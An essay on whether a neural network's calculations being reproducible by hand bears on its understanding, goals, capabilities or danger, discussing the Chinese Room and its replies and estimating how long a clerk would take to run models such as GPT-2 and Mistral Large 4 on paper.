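# Whether Slow Hand Simulation of a Neural Network Undercuts Claims About Its Capabilities

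## The argument from hand simulation and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers set by training. Running it consists of multiplying, adding and comparing, so a person with the numbers, the instructions and enough paper could do the same calculations. Working through a program's calculations step by step with pencil and paper is called hand simulation. Some people infer from the possibility of hand simulation that a network cannot understand anything, plan, want anything or be dangerous, however well it performs.

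Alan Turing described an early form of this idea in 1948. His "paper machine" was a program written in ordinary English for a person to follow, and he wrote one that played chess. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the operator did not need to know chess, or even that the symbols going in and out were chess moves. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used the same idea in the Chinese Room, the best-known argument against machine understanding.

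### What a neural network calculates

An artificial neuron is just a place to hold a number. *What is an LLM?* (Davis 2026), a talk for a lay audience, describes neurons arranged in layers, with the numbers in one layer determining the numbers in the next. The weights, or parameters, set how strongly each neuron raises or lowers another's number. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights and release the network. Davis's teaching example, which learns to spell "banana", has 18 weights, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, has 175 billion.

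A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads and produces tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output, and in a language model it ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sloan's *Winter Garden* gives the remaining steps in a few lines of code. The program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

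Maciej's *Pen & Paper LM 160* presents a language model small enough to run by hand in a notebook. It has 160 weights and a vocabulary of 12 labels, including TASK, PLAN, DO, CHECK and DONE, and it looks only at the last two tokens. Given TASK alone, the person running it treats TASK as both the previous and the current token, looks up a row of four numbers for each, and adds both rows to a third, fixed row. The sums are 0, −2, 2 and 4. Negative numbers are replaced with zero, leaving 0, 0, 2 and 4. To score each of the 12 labels, the person multiplies these four numbers by the label's four weights, adds the products, and adds the label's constant. Because the first two numbers are zero, only PLAN's last two weights, 1 and 3, affect its score. Its constant is −2, so the score is 2 × 1 + 4 × 3 − 2 = 12. No other label scores above 1, so the model outputs PLAN. Three more passes give DO, CHECK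 and DONE.

Commercial models add an operation called attention, which calculates how strongly each token in the text affects the others. This is also multiplication and addition. *Transformers With Pencil* (Rai, 2026) works through a whole transformer block, the unit that such models stack in layers, for a two-word text. Foreman, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what the clerk would need to reproduce a real answer from Claude, Anthropic's language model: the input text, the layout of the network, every weight, the table that cuts text into tokens, the exact rules of arithmetic, and a sequence of random numbers. The random numbers are needed because chat programs usually choose among the likely tokens partly by chance. With the same numbers, the clerk would arrive at the same answer, word for word.

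### The argument and its recent defenders

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person could carry out every step of the network's calculation on paper.
2. The paper process would have no understanding, no plans and no goals.
3. Carrying out the same steps faster makes no difference to that.
4. So the network has no understanding, no plans and no goals.

"Could" in premise 1 means logically possible, that is, free of contradiction. Nobody supposes that a clerk would live to finish.

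Recent versions of the argument that involve language models are mostly about consciousness. Foreman thinks the possibility of running Claude by hand suggests that such models are not conscious. Vasco, on the same forum, reposted a "Pen & Paper Argument" from a website that collects arguments about digital consciousness. According to this argument, if an algorithm is conscious when a computer runs it, and only the algorithm matters, then someone could produce the same consciousness by multiplying the matrices by hand "over as many years as it takes". Vasco does not see how any set of such simple operations could be conscious, and so rejects the assumption that only the algorithm matters.

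Others make claims about more than consciousness. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI commented that language models do not reason because "they're just doing math". Saba argues in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a blog post from the period of GPT-4, that they can never be harmful. A dangerous entity, Saba says, must adopt a goal, divide it into subgoals, and know when it has achieved each one before moving to the next. This requires telling what has become true from what has not. Saba holds that a language model cannot do this, and that "I know" does not even apply to it, since "it only computes multiplication and weighted addition". Saba does not mention the clerk, but the clerk example illustrates the same reason for denying that the model knows anything.

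Philosophers disagree about which steps, if any, to reject. Defenders of the systems reply reject premise 2 because they think the whole system of person, rules and paper may understand even though the person does not. Daniel Dennett rejected premise 3 because he thought speed is part of what makes a process intelligent. Searle accepted every step as applied to understanding because, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have."

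### Understanding, capability, goals and planning

Much of the disagreement over premise 2 comes from its vocabulary. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "understanding" has no agreed definition. Accounts differ on whether a machine can have it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write.

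Two senses of "understanding" matter most for the argument from hand simulation. In the demanding sense, understanding requires a conscious experience of grasping what the words mean. Searle's later writings lean toward this sense and restate the conclusion of the Chinese Room in terms of consciousness. In the undemanding sense, understanding is competence, so someone understands a sentence or a problem if they can answer questions about it, draw the right inferences from it and apply it to a new case. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that today's models think and understand in this second sense, and does not assume that they have any experience.

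A capability is what a system can reliably do on a kind of task under stated conditions. Reliability matters because a single success or failure may be due to chance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) expresses this requirement as E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, where m is the score that model M gets on question q with prompt p, E is the average over many questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average must stay well above the baseline despite small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since an ambiguous question or a misread answer could explain the failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability when the model's chance of success exceeds a set threshold with limited computation.

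None of these definitions involves consciousness or the material of the machine. A computation budget limits the number of steps, however long they take, so a clerk and a data centre could both stay within it. But a time-limited capability has a deadline, which a clerk can miss even if every sum is correct.

A goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about from different starting points, changing course when something gets in the way. Planning means comparing possible courses of action by their likely results before taking the first step, and choosing between them in light of a goal. Both definitions concern what a process does. Chiang (2026) requires more in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, holding that a program without a body could have no desires at all. Desire in that sense involves feeling, and a system could have goals without feeling anything.

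The notebook model shows why planning needs a definition. It produces the words PLAN, DO and CHECK in order without planning anything. On the pass after PLAN, all four sums are zero or below, so the weights on them have no effect, and the model produces DO because its constant, 7, is the highest on the list. This process doesn't compare courses of action. A much larger calculation might, but finding out would require examining what it does.

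### Four conclusions, four different premises

People draw at least four conclusions from hand simulation, and each needs its own version of premise 2.

| Conclusion about the network | What premise 2 must claim about the paper process |
|---|---|
| It understands nothing | Nothing in the paper process understands |
| It has no plans or goals | Nothing in the paper calculation compares courses of action or steers towards an outcome |
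| It has no impressive ability | The paper process would not produce the impressive answers |
| It is not dangerous | The paper process could not lead to serious harm |

The claim about understanding is most plausible in the demanding sense, which involves experience, because most people find it hard to believe that a clerk's growing pile of paper has experiences. Defenders of the systems reply distrust this intuition, but it is at least relevant to understanding in that sense. It has much less force against understanding as competence, because the answers on the paper would be exactly as apt as those on the screen.

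The clerk's ignorance of what the sums are for doesn't settle whether the network has plans or goals. A person who works through a chess program by hand may not know that chess exists, but the program can still compare the available moves.

The claim about ability conflicts with premise 1. A clerk who carries out every step correctly produces the same tokens as the network, so a good answer is still good. Searle's own Chinese Room story depends on this, since the room's replies are good enough to pass for a Chinese speaker's.

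A paper process looks harmless, but the obvious reason is that it is slow. Anyone who relies on that reason must reject premise 3, which holds that speed makes no difference. Saba instead infers a lack of danger from a lack of knowledge and intentions, which requires the further premise that nothing can be dangerous in the relevant way without them.

Several people who deny that AI is conscious do not take the later steps. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that no program can ever be conscious, but assumes no limit on how intelligent programs may become and sees nothing short of divine intervention that would stop AI from wiping out humanity. Chiang doubts that language models will ever be as reliable as conventional software, but writes that their lack of experience has "little bearing" on whether they are useful or economically important. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in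 *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, contend that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience, which allows for a great deal of intelligence without it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) is a mixed case. It accepts that language models can reason, translate and summarise, and denies that computation can produce consciousness, but adds that some human capabilities, those rooted in a living body, will remain beyond language models. That last claim rests on a theory of what bodies and consciousness contribute to action, and hand simulation alone would not establish it.

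### Running premise 3 in the other direction

If speed makes no difference, we can also reason from the fast process to the slow one. Language models prove theorems. In *Unconscious by default?*, written at the start of December, the cognitive scientist Fleming (2026) called the preceding weeks' advances in mathematics "staggering". By premise 3, the same steps on paper would prove the same theorems. A proof is a good test case because its correctness does not depend on who wrote it or how long the writing took, so a mathematician can check the clerk's proof without knowing where it came from.

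In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*, de Wynter (2026) built and trained a simple neural network inside a video game to warn against crediting language models with human attributes. De Wynter argues that if a language model has morality or understanding, then so might any other medium that can run the same calculation, including LEGO. The full abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), adds that the responses to prompts could stay the same from one medium to another while people's interpretation of the behaviour changed. A proof is one such response, so it would stay the same if the calculation were done on paper, whether or not people would still call the process intelligent.

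The argument about consciousness can be reversed in the same way. A reader of Language Log argued that if Claude is conscious in a data centre, it remains conscious on a slower machine, and quoted a novel by Greg Egan in support: "One instruction per millennium. It makes no difference." But there is no agreement on whether either the model or the hand simulation is conscious. The post *Does Hand-Computing GPT-5 Create Consciousness?* presents the result as a dilemma. Either the physical material matters, which needs explaining, or writing out arithmetic could produce an experience. Premise 3 links the two processes but doesn't establish which one to reason from. That choice is easy for mathematical ability, because people can read the proofs.

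It is harder to show that a hand simulation preserves a network's danger. A clerk who simulated a network that finds ways into computer systems would eventually write down the same way in, but by then the owners might have replaced the computers. Unlike a proof, which is still a proof if it takes a thousand years to write out, a break-in has to happen while the target system exists. The ability to carry one out is therefore a time-limited capability, and how far the clerk falls short of it depends on how long the calculations take.

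## How long a language model would take to run by hand

*Pen & Paper LM 160*, the notebook model, is small enough for an exact count of the steps. Suppose the text so far is the single label QUESTION. The person copies out three rows of four numbers: QUESTION's row in the previous-token table (0, 4, −2, 0), its row in the current-token table (0, 1, −1, 3) and the fixed row (1, 1, 1, 2). Adding them column by column takes eight additions and gives 1, 6, −2 and 5. The person then applies the cut-off at zero, which changes −2 to 0.

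Scoring each of the 12 labels now takes four multiplications and four additions. CHECK has weights 2, 1, −3 and 2 and constant −1, so it scores 1 × 2 + 6 × 1 + 0 × (−3) + 5 × 2 − 1 = 17. PLAN scores 5, ANSWER scores 4 and the other nine labels score below zero, so the person writes CHECK. The full pass takes 48 multiplications and 56 additions, or 104 operations, not counting the comparisons used to find negative numbers and the highest score. At ten seconds an operation, that is about 17 minutes.

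This pass doesn't use most of the model's 160 weights. The two token tables hold 96 of them, and the person reads only eight of those, without multiplying any. Nearly all the work comes from the 48 output weights, each of which requires one multiplication and one addition.

### Scaling up

The same counting method works for large models. The technical report *CWM* (2025) derives a count of 2N operations per token for a block of N weights, because the program multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early source of the rule, leaves the token tables out of N. A program only looks up rows in those tables, as in the notebook.

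The rule is simplest to apply to dense models, which use every weight on every token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is dense and has 124 million weights. It uses its token table a second time to score the output, so nearly all of its weights count toward the total. One token takes about 248 million operations, or 79 years of nonstop work at ten seconds per operation.

Unlike dense models, many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. Mistral, a French AI company, announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 as a model with a trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model contains 128 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and sends each token through four of them plus one that all tokens share. Including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, 52 billion weights are active.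 Mistral has published the weights, so a clerk could obtain them.

| Model | Weights used per token | Operations per token | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 248 million | 79 years |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | 98 billion | 31,000 years |
| GPT-3.5, if dense | 175 billion | 350 billion | 110,000 years |
| A dense model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 630,000 years |

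These times assume that the person works 24 hours a day. Someone who worked eight hours a day would take three times as long. Ten seconds is also a low estimate for multiplying numbers with several digits. If each operation took a minute, every time in the table would be six times longer.

A model's total size is a poor guide to how long a clerk would take to compute each token. Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, had 675 billion weights and used 41 billion of them for each token (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Its successor, Large 4, has about 50% more weights but would take the clerk only 20% more work per token.

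If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would need about 42 minutes per token to run the trillion-weight dense model. They would need about two minutes per token to run Mistral Large 4, or about 17 hours for a 500-token answer.

*VRAM Estimation*, a set of technical notes, lists about 900 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 2,250 trillion for its successor, the B200. At a round 10^15 operations a second, a chip is 10^16 times faster than a person who does one operation every ten seconds, so one second of its work would take that person about 320 million years. Even if all of humanity divided the work perfectly, it would be about a million times slower than the chip. These are top speeds for arithmetic, and real chips often fall short of them while waiting for data from memory. The ratio is the same for small and large models, so working by hand slows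 the computation by a constant factor rather than exponentially.

One clerk working by hand would take about six times as long as writing has existed to produce a single token of Mistral Large 4. None of this refutes premise 1, but it affects how much weight to put on premise 2, which requires people to judge a process nobody has seen.

### What the rule leaves out

The 2N operations apply to each token a model reads or writes. If someone asked Mistral Large 4 a question 20 tokens long, the clerk would need about 620,000 years to reach the first word of the answer. The clerk would not have to process the earlier tokens again for each new one. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) explains that attention needs only two sets of numbers from each earlier token, called keys and values, which the clerk can keep on file.

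Attention itself adds work that the rule ignores. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) puts the full count for one token at roughly

2N + 4TLd,

where T is the number of tokens in the text so far, L is the number of layers, and d is the number of values per token that attention works with in each layer. The first part stays the same throughout, while the second grows with the text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a d of 768, and a limit of 1,024 tokens. At that limit attention adds about 38 million operations, or 12 years on top of the 79.

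For long texts, attention can take more work than the weights. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) examines Mistral Large 2, an older dense model with 123 billion weights, which stores about 360 kilobytes, or some 180,000 two-byte numbers, for each token of text. Twelve parts of the attention calculation each multiply every one of these numbers once and add the result, so each earlier token adds about 4.3 million operations to the work on the next one. By about 57,000 tokens, attention takes as many operations as the weights. At 100,000 tokens, the clerk would spend 78,000 years on the weights and 137,000 on attention to produce one token.

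Writing down 180,000 numbers at ten seconds each would add three weeks per token, far less than the arithmetic takes. Finding the weights could add more time than that. The weights of Mistral Large 4 would fill about a billion pages if printed at a thousand to a page, and ten seconds is not long enough to fetch the right page.

The estimates for eight billion people also ignore coordination. GPT-2 small needs only 248 million operations per token, so dividing the work perfectly among eight billion people implies a third of a second per token, which is less time than a person needs for one multiplication. In reality, most people would have nothing to do. Each layer uses the results of the one before it, so the people working on the second layer must wait for the first, and someone has to carry the numbers between them.

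### What stays the same and what changes

If the clerk makes no mistakes, a hand simulation matches the chip in three respects and differs in others.

| Feature | On paper, compared with a chip |
|---|---|
| Output | The same tokens, given the same random numbers |
| Intermediate values | The same number at every step |
| Response to other inputs | The same, including for questions that nobody asked |
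| Delay | 10^16 times longer |
| Volume of output | About 1/400 of a Mistral Large 4 token in 79 years, against up to 10,000 tokens a second |
| Errors | Frequent, unless people check the work |
| Energy | About 10^15 times more per operation |

Running a program differs from copying out its results because the same procedure would also give the program's results for other inputs. Someone who copied a finished conversation would write the same words as the clerk, but only the clerk's weights and rules determine what the reply to a different question would have been. If the notebook model's text had been TASK instead of QUESTION, the same tables would have given PLAN. To handle other inputs for Mistral Large 4, the clerk would need the full trillion weights, even though any one token uses only 49 billion of them, because a different text could use different experts.

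The energy figure compares a person with a chip. A person uses about 100 watts, so a ten-second operation takes 1,000 joules. The chip draws about a kilowatt and uses around a trillionth of a joule per operation. Computing one token of Mistral Large 4 by hand would take 27 million kilowatt-hours of food energy.

A network run by hand reaches the same answers through the same computation, so they are as correct as they would be on a computer. It produces them more slowly and in smaller numbers, which affects what they can bring about in the world. Whether the delay also matters to intelligence is a separate dispute.

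### How rare slips must be

If each operation has the same small, independent chance p of a slip, a token that takes n operations has no slips with probability (1 − p)^n. For an even chance of a token without slips, p must be about 0.69/n. Mistral Large 4 takes 98 billion operations per token, which allows one slip in about 140 billion operations. A 500-token answer would allow one in about 70 trillion. A fairly careful person who slipped once in a thousand operations would make about 98 million slips in a single token.

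Many slips would not change which label wins. In the notebook example, CHECK won by 12 points. If the person had written 9 for 5 × 2, CHECK would still have won. But if the person had lost track of a sign and written −10, CHECK would have fallen to −3 and PLAN would have won with 5. The wrong label would then have gone into the next pass. Without further slips, the model would have produced QUESTION, PLAN, ANSWER, CHECK, DONE instead of QUESTION, CHECK, ANSWER, DONE.

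Large networks also tolerate a lot of rounding. *Inference economics of language models* includes figures for a model running with 4-bit weights, each of which can take only 16 values. Small errors in the last digit are therefore unlikely to ruin an answer. A misplaced decimal point is more serious because it can make a number thousands of times too large, and every later layer uses the result.

Checking reduces the error rate quickly. If four people do each operation separately and repeat it whenever they disagree, an error gets through only when all four write the same wrong number. If each person makes a mistake once in a thousand operations, that happens less than once in a trillion operations, and a token of Mistral Large 4 would contain no errors at least nine times in ten. Adding a fifth person would achieve the same for a 500-token answer. Accuracy therefore takes four or five times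 the labour, which is very little next to a factor of 10^16. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a smudged weight on the printed page could mislead all five people in the same way.

### Real slow runs

People have run programs by hand, though never a modern language model. Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote a chess program, which Turing ran with pencil and paper. Friedel and Kasparov (2017) describe its rules in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*. The program gave each piece a value, from 1 for a pawn to 10 for a queen, and followed captures until no more were possible. It then added points for features of the position, such as the square root of the number of moves open to a piece. Friedel and Kasparov give the time per move as fifteen to twenty minutes in one place and more than half an hour in another. The program beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner,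 and in 1952 lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie in 29 moves.

In 2004 the chess software company ChessBase programmed Turing's rules into a computer, which needed less than five milliseconds for a move. Its moves differed from the recorded game in ten places, starting with the first move, where Turing had advanced the king's pawn two squares and the computer advanced it one. The longer advance earns 0.2 points more for the pawn but loses 0.4 for the king's safety, so the shorter one scores higher under the rules. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote a separate version that produced most of the same differences. When Friedel asked Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, where the bug might be, Michie replied, "you should look for it in Alan Turing!" Champernowne admitted that he and Turing had probably been "a bit slapdash" and made several slips.

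Friedel and Kasparov think that Turing also used intuition to discard moves that looked bad without working out their scores, and the arithmetic supports this. The program looked three half-moves ahead, and there are 8,902 ways to play three half-moves from the opening position. Going through them all at ten seconds each would take about a day. An operator who carries out every step doesn't need to know chess, but Turing's knowledge of chess affected his game against Glennie, so that game is weak evidence of what a faithful hand simulation would do.

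In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had a group of people carry out the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's account from a memoir. Newell and Simon wrote the program's rules in English on index cards, wrote the axioms of logic on others, and gave the cards to Simon's wife, the three Simon children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students. Each person acted as one part of the program or its memory and responded when the part above called on it. Simon wrote that they were "successful in proving the theorems given them." This is better evidence than the chess game that a group can produce a result by following rules that each member sees only in part. But following a rule in English takes more common sense than multiplying two numbers, so the group may have supplied some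 of the intelligence itself.

The closest thing to a slow run of a modern language model took place in the computer game Minecraft, where players can build working circuits out of redstone, a material that carries signals. GamesRadar reported that a player called sammyuri released a video in September 2025 of CraftGPT, a small language model made entirely from such circuits. The model has 5,087,280 weights, according to TechSpot's *Gamer builds functional version of ChatGPT inside Minecraft using 439 million blocks*. It takes about two hours to respond with software that speeds the game up 40,000 times, and would take more than ten years without it.

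In *CraftGPT*, sammyuri warns that the model tends to go off topic, write ungrammatically or produce garbage, and that it can take in only 64 tokens at a time. The model's small size is a more likely cause of the poor replies than its slowness. PC Gamer reported that sammyuri's "poor old laptop" could handle only about five million weights.

A person would need a little over three years per token to run CraftGPT by hand, or about 206 years to fill its 64-token window. Even at the game's normal speed, the redstone circuits would be up to 20 times faster. sammyuri recommends first testing a prompt with different starting values for the random numbers on an emulator, which is an ordinary program that imitates the circuits. This helps because, with the same prompt and starting value, the emulator should give the reply that the Minecraft machine will take hours to reach.

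## Whether anything understands when a person carries out the steps

According to Premise 2, the paper process has no understanding, plans or goals. Nobody can watch a clerk run a modern language model by hand, so philosophers rely on imagined cases. One of the best known predates the electronic computer by more than two centuries.

### The mill and the stadium

In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a person could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that neither a machine nor anything else made of parts can perceive.

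Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that interpreters disagree about how this argument works. Some think it depends on the lack of a mechanical explanation, others on the unity of a mind. If it depends on what the visitor can see, it would also imply that an adding machine can't add. A visitor to an enlarged adding machine would see only wheels turning other wheels, but the machine would still add. To recognise the addition, the visitor would need to know which numbers the wheels stand for and follow how they change.

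*The Game* (Dneprov, 1961) is a Soviet short story in which 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for about four hours. The narrator takes each number from one neighbour, cuts it down to its first four digits and tells another neighbour the result. The next day Professor Zarubin explains that they were acting as the parts of a computer called the Ural, and that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them knows Portuguese. The Georgian delegation stored the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. The translation is right except for the last word, which came out as nonsense, apparently because a bored student left early.

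Zarubin asks whether machines can think, and the hall shouts "No!" One student, Golovin, objects that nobody credits a single neuron with thoughts either, since a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case "machine superthoughts" must have filled the air of the stadium, and Golovin sits down. The reply ridicules Golovin's objection without answering it. The participants' ignorance of Portuguese doesn't show whether the stadium as a whole understood it. But one translated sentence is poor evidence that it did, even if understanding means only competence. The story gives no sign that the stadium could have answered a question about the sentence.

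### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a single person carrying out all the steps and getting every answer right. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't include that fact. It used a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

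Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with a script, a story and some questions, all in Chinese, which he can't read or even tell apart from Japanese. He follows rules written in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back, identifying each symbol only by its shape. The rules are so good that people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. They also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those in the ordinary way. From outside, his Chinese answers look as good as his English ones, but he understands only the English.

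The room is meant as a counterexample to what Searle calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program understands simply because it runs that program. If strong AI were true, anyone who ran the program would come to understand Chinese, but in the thought experiment Searle runs it and still doesn't understand the language.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) restated the argument in terms of syntax (the form of symbols) and semantics (their meaning).

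- Axiom 1: programs are purely syntactic.
- Axiom 2: minds have semantic contents.
- Axiom 3: syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
- Conclusion: programs alone are not enough for minds.

Searle's conclusion was only that running a program does not guarantee a mind. He did not claim to have shown that computers can't think, since people can describe the brain as a computer too, and brains think. He called it "up for grabs" whether only living things can think. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that the paper process has no understanding at all, whatever the source. Searle believed that as well, and put the computer's understanding at zero, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

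Most of the dispute is about Searle's axiom 3, that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that this assumes what Searle set out to prove, because classical AI was an attempt to find out whether the right arrangement of syntactic steps could produce the mental states people have. The Churchlands allowed that the axiom might be true but thought nobody yet knew enough about meaning to say so.

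Searle considered axiom 3 a logical truth and defended it with an example. A bored operator could take the Chinese symbols to be chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols rules out either reading, so he concluded that they have no meaning of their own. This is convincing for a handful of symbols, but less so for a long conversation together with all the replies that the same rules would give to other questions. The operator would need an enormous codebook to read all of that as legal chess, and the chess would come from the codebook rather than the symbols.

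The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the step from axiom 3 to the conclusion. In his parody, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to treat the process of carrying out instructions as if it were only the written instructions. A running program is also a physical process with physical effects. Searle answered this kind of objection by arguing that supporters of strong AI hold that the hardware makes no difference, so they can't appeal to anything it contributes.

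Other critics agree that the room lacks understanding, but they attribute this to its lack of contact with the world. People can connect the word "hamburger" with the food because they have seen and eaten hamburgers, and a computer with cameras and arms might learn to do the same. In response, Searle imagined the room inside a robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's legs, but he still doesn't know what any of them mean. He added that the critics' reply concedes his main point, because it makes understanding depend on more than the program.

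### Who would do the understanding

Supporters of the systems reply say that Searle should ask whether the whole system understands, because the operator is only one part of it, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper.

Searle answered by supposing that the person memorises the rulebook and the stored symbols, does all the working in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so, Searle argued, neither does the system.

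Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, finds a logical gap in the original argument. The operator's ignorance of Chinese does not entail that the system is ignorant of it, just as a company may have sold pyjamas to Korea even if its cleaner never has. Having the operator memorise the rules closes this gap only if we also accept that when a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it either.

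Copeland's counterexample to this principle is a man kidnapped by rogue researchers, who program a small area of his brain to prove theorems in a branch of logic he has never learned. They connect it to a screen, and he sees the results but doesn't understand them. Part of him can prove the theorems even though he cannot. Searle could reply that the man can prove them even if he denies it, but then the operator's report that he doesn't understand Chinese would not be evidence that he doesn't.

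Copeland objects that the operator's ignorance leaves open whether the system understands. He does not conclude that it does, and he thinks that Schank's program understood nothing. The objection works best for abilities, because someone who thinks that understanding must be conscious can accept that a patch of brain tissue proves theorems and still deny that it understands them.

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that Searle had confused two levels of description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that when Searle memorises the rules, he merely implements the system, and that his failure to understand is irrelevant. Similarly, someone who memorised Turing's chess program without knowing the game would still carry out a calculation that values a queen above a pawn.

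David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese Room, asked whose answers the room gives. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't describe Searle. Cole then imagined one operator running a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and opinions and the Korean answers another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Because their traits conflict, the two speakers can't both be the operator or both be the whole system. If they have minds, those minds are distinct from the operator's, and we can't infer from the operator's ignorance of Korean what the Korean speaker understands.

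This is the virtual mind reply. A virtual agent is one that a running program creates, like a character in a video game. A clerk could set up Cole's case with a language model by alternating between two conversations, using the same weights for both. One might begin with an instruction to answer as a Chinese engineer, and the other as a Korean schoolteacher. But a novelist can also invent two characters who deny knowing each other's language, and neither character understands anything. Cole's case gives a good reason not to rely on the operator's testimony, but it doesn't establish that another mind is present.

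Searle thought the systems reply implied that minds are everywhere. We can describe the stomach as processing information, with food as its input, so he saw no principled reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding but not the stomach. One difference is that the room would give a sensible reply to a new question about hamburgers, and the stomach wouldn't, however we described its contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers and Ned Block made a similar point when Searle later claimed that people could interpret even a wall as running a program. They argued that if a real computer's input had been different, it would have gone through different states, as its program specifies.

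### Harnad's and Penrose's defences

Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who edited the journal that published Searle's article, at first planned to refute it. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) instead gives a version of the argument that doesn't need the axioms. He argues against computationalism, the theory that mental states are simply computational states. Computational states don't depend on the hardware, so if computationalism is true, every machine that runs the same program has the same mental states.

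Normally nobody can look inside another being to check for mental states, but Searle can become one of the machines by carrying out the program himself. Harnad calls this opportunity "Searle's Periscope". Searle finds no understanding of Chinese, so computationalists must accept that no other machine understands Chinese just by running that program. Replying that the computer is the right kind of hardware and Searle the wrong kind would mean giving up computationalism, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter.

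Harnad argues that defenders of the systems reply have to suppose that a second mind has appeared in Searle's head without his knowledge, merely because he memorised the rules and shuffled a great many meaningless symbols. Harnad considers this no better than the speculation people could use to rescue creationism. A second mind is possible, so the argument is not a proof, but Harnad thinks Searle's verdict is the only plausible one given what we know.

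Critics can also say that Searle understands Chinese unconsciously. Harnad grants that people sometimes dial a telephone number they can't consciously recall, but he argues that exchanging letters for a lifetime without any idea what they meant would be more like sleepwalking than like understanding a language. He accepts that the whole argument therefore depends on treating understanding as a conscious state.

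The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended Searle by imagining a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" could accompany a person's work without affecting that person's own consciousness. What the workers write and pass on already explains every answer, so nobody would need an extra understanding to explain them, and none of the workers could notice it.

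Cole's thought experiment counts against this intuition. Suppose that every neuron in his brain were conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would find it just as implausible that together they understood English, and they would be wrong. Harnad is harder to answer because he claims only that a second conscious mind is a great deal to believe in without evidence. It seems fair to ask defenders of the systems reply for that evidence if understanding has to be conscious, but if understanding is competence, the system's answers already provide the evidence. Harnad also thinks Searle went too far, since a running program might still be part of a system that understands.

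### From a rulebook to a network

The rules in Searle's room are about Chinese symbols. A clerk running a neural network would handle Chinese symbols only at the beginning and end of each pass, when converting tokens into numbers and back, and would do arithmetic in between.

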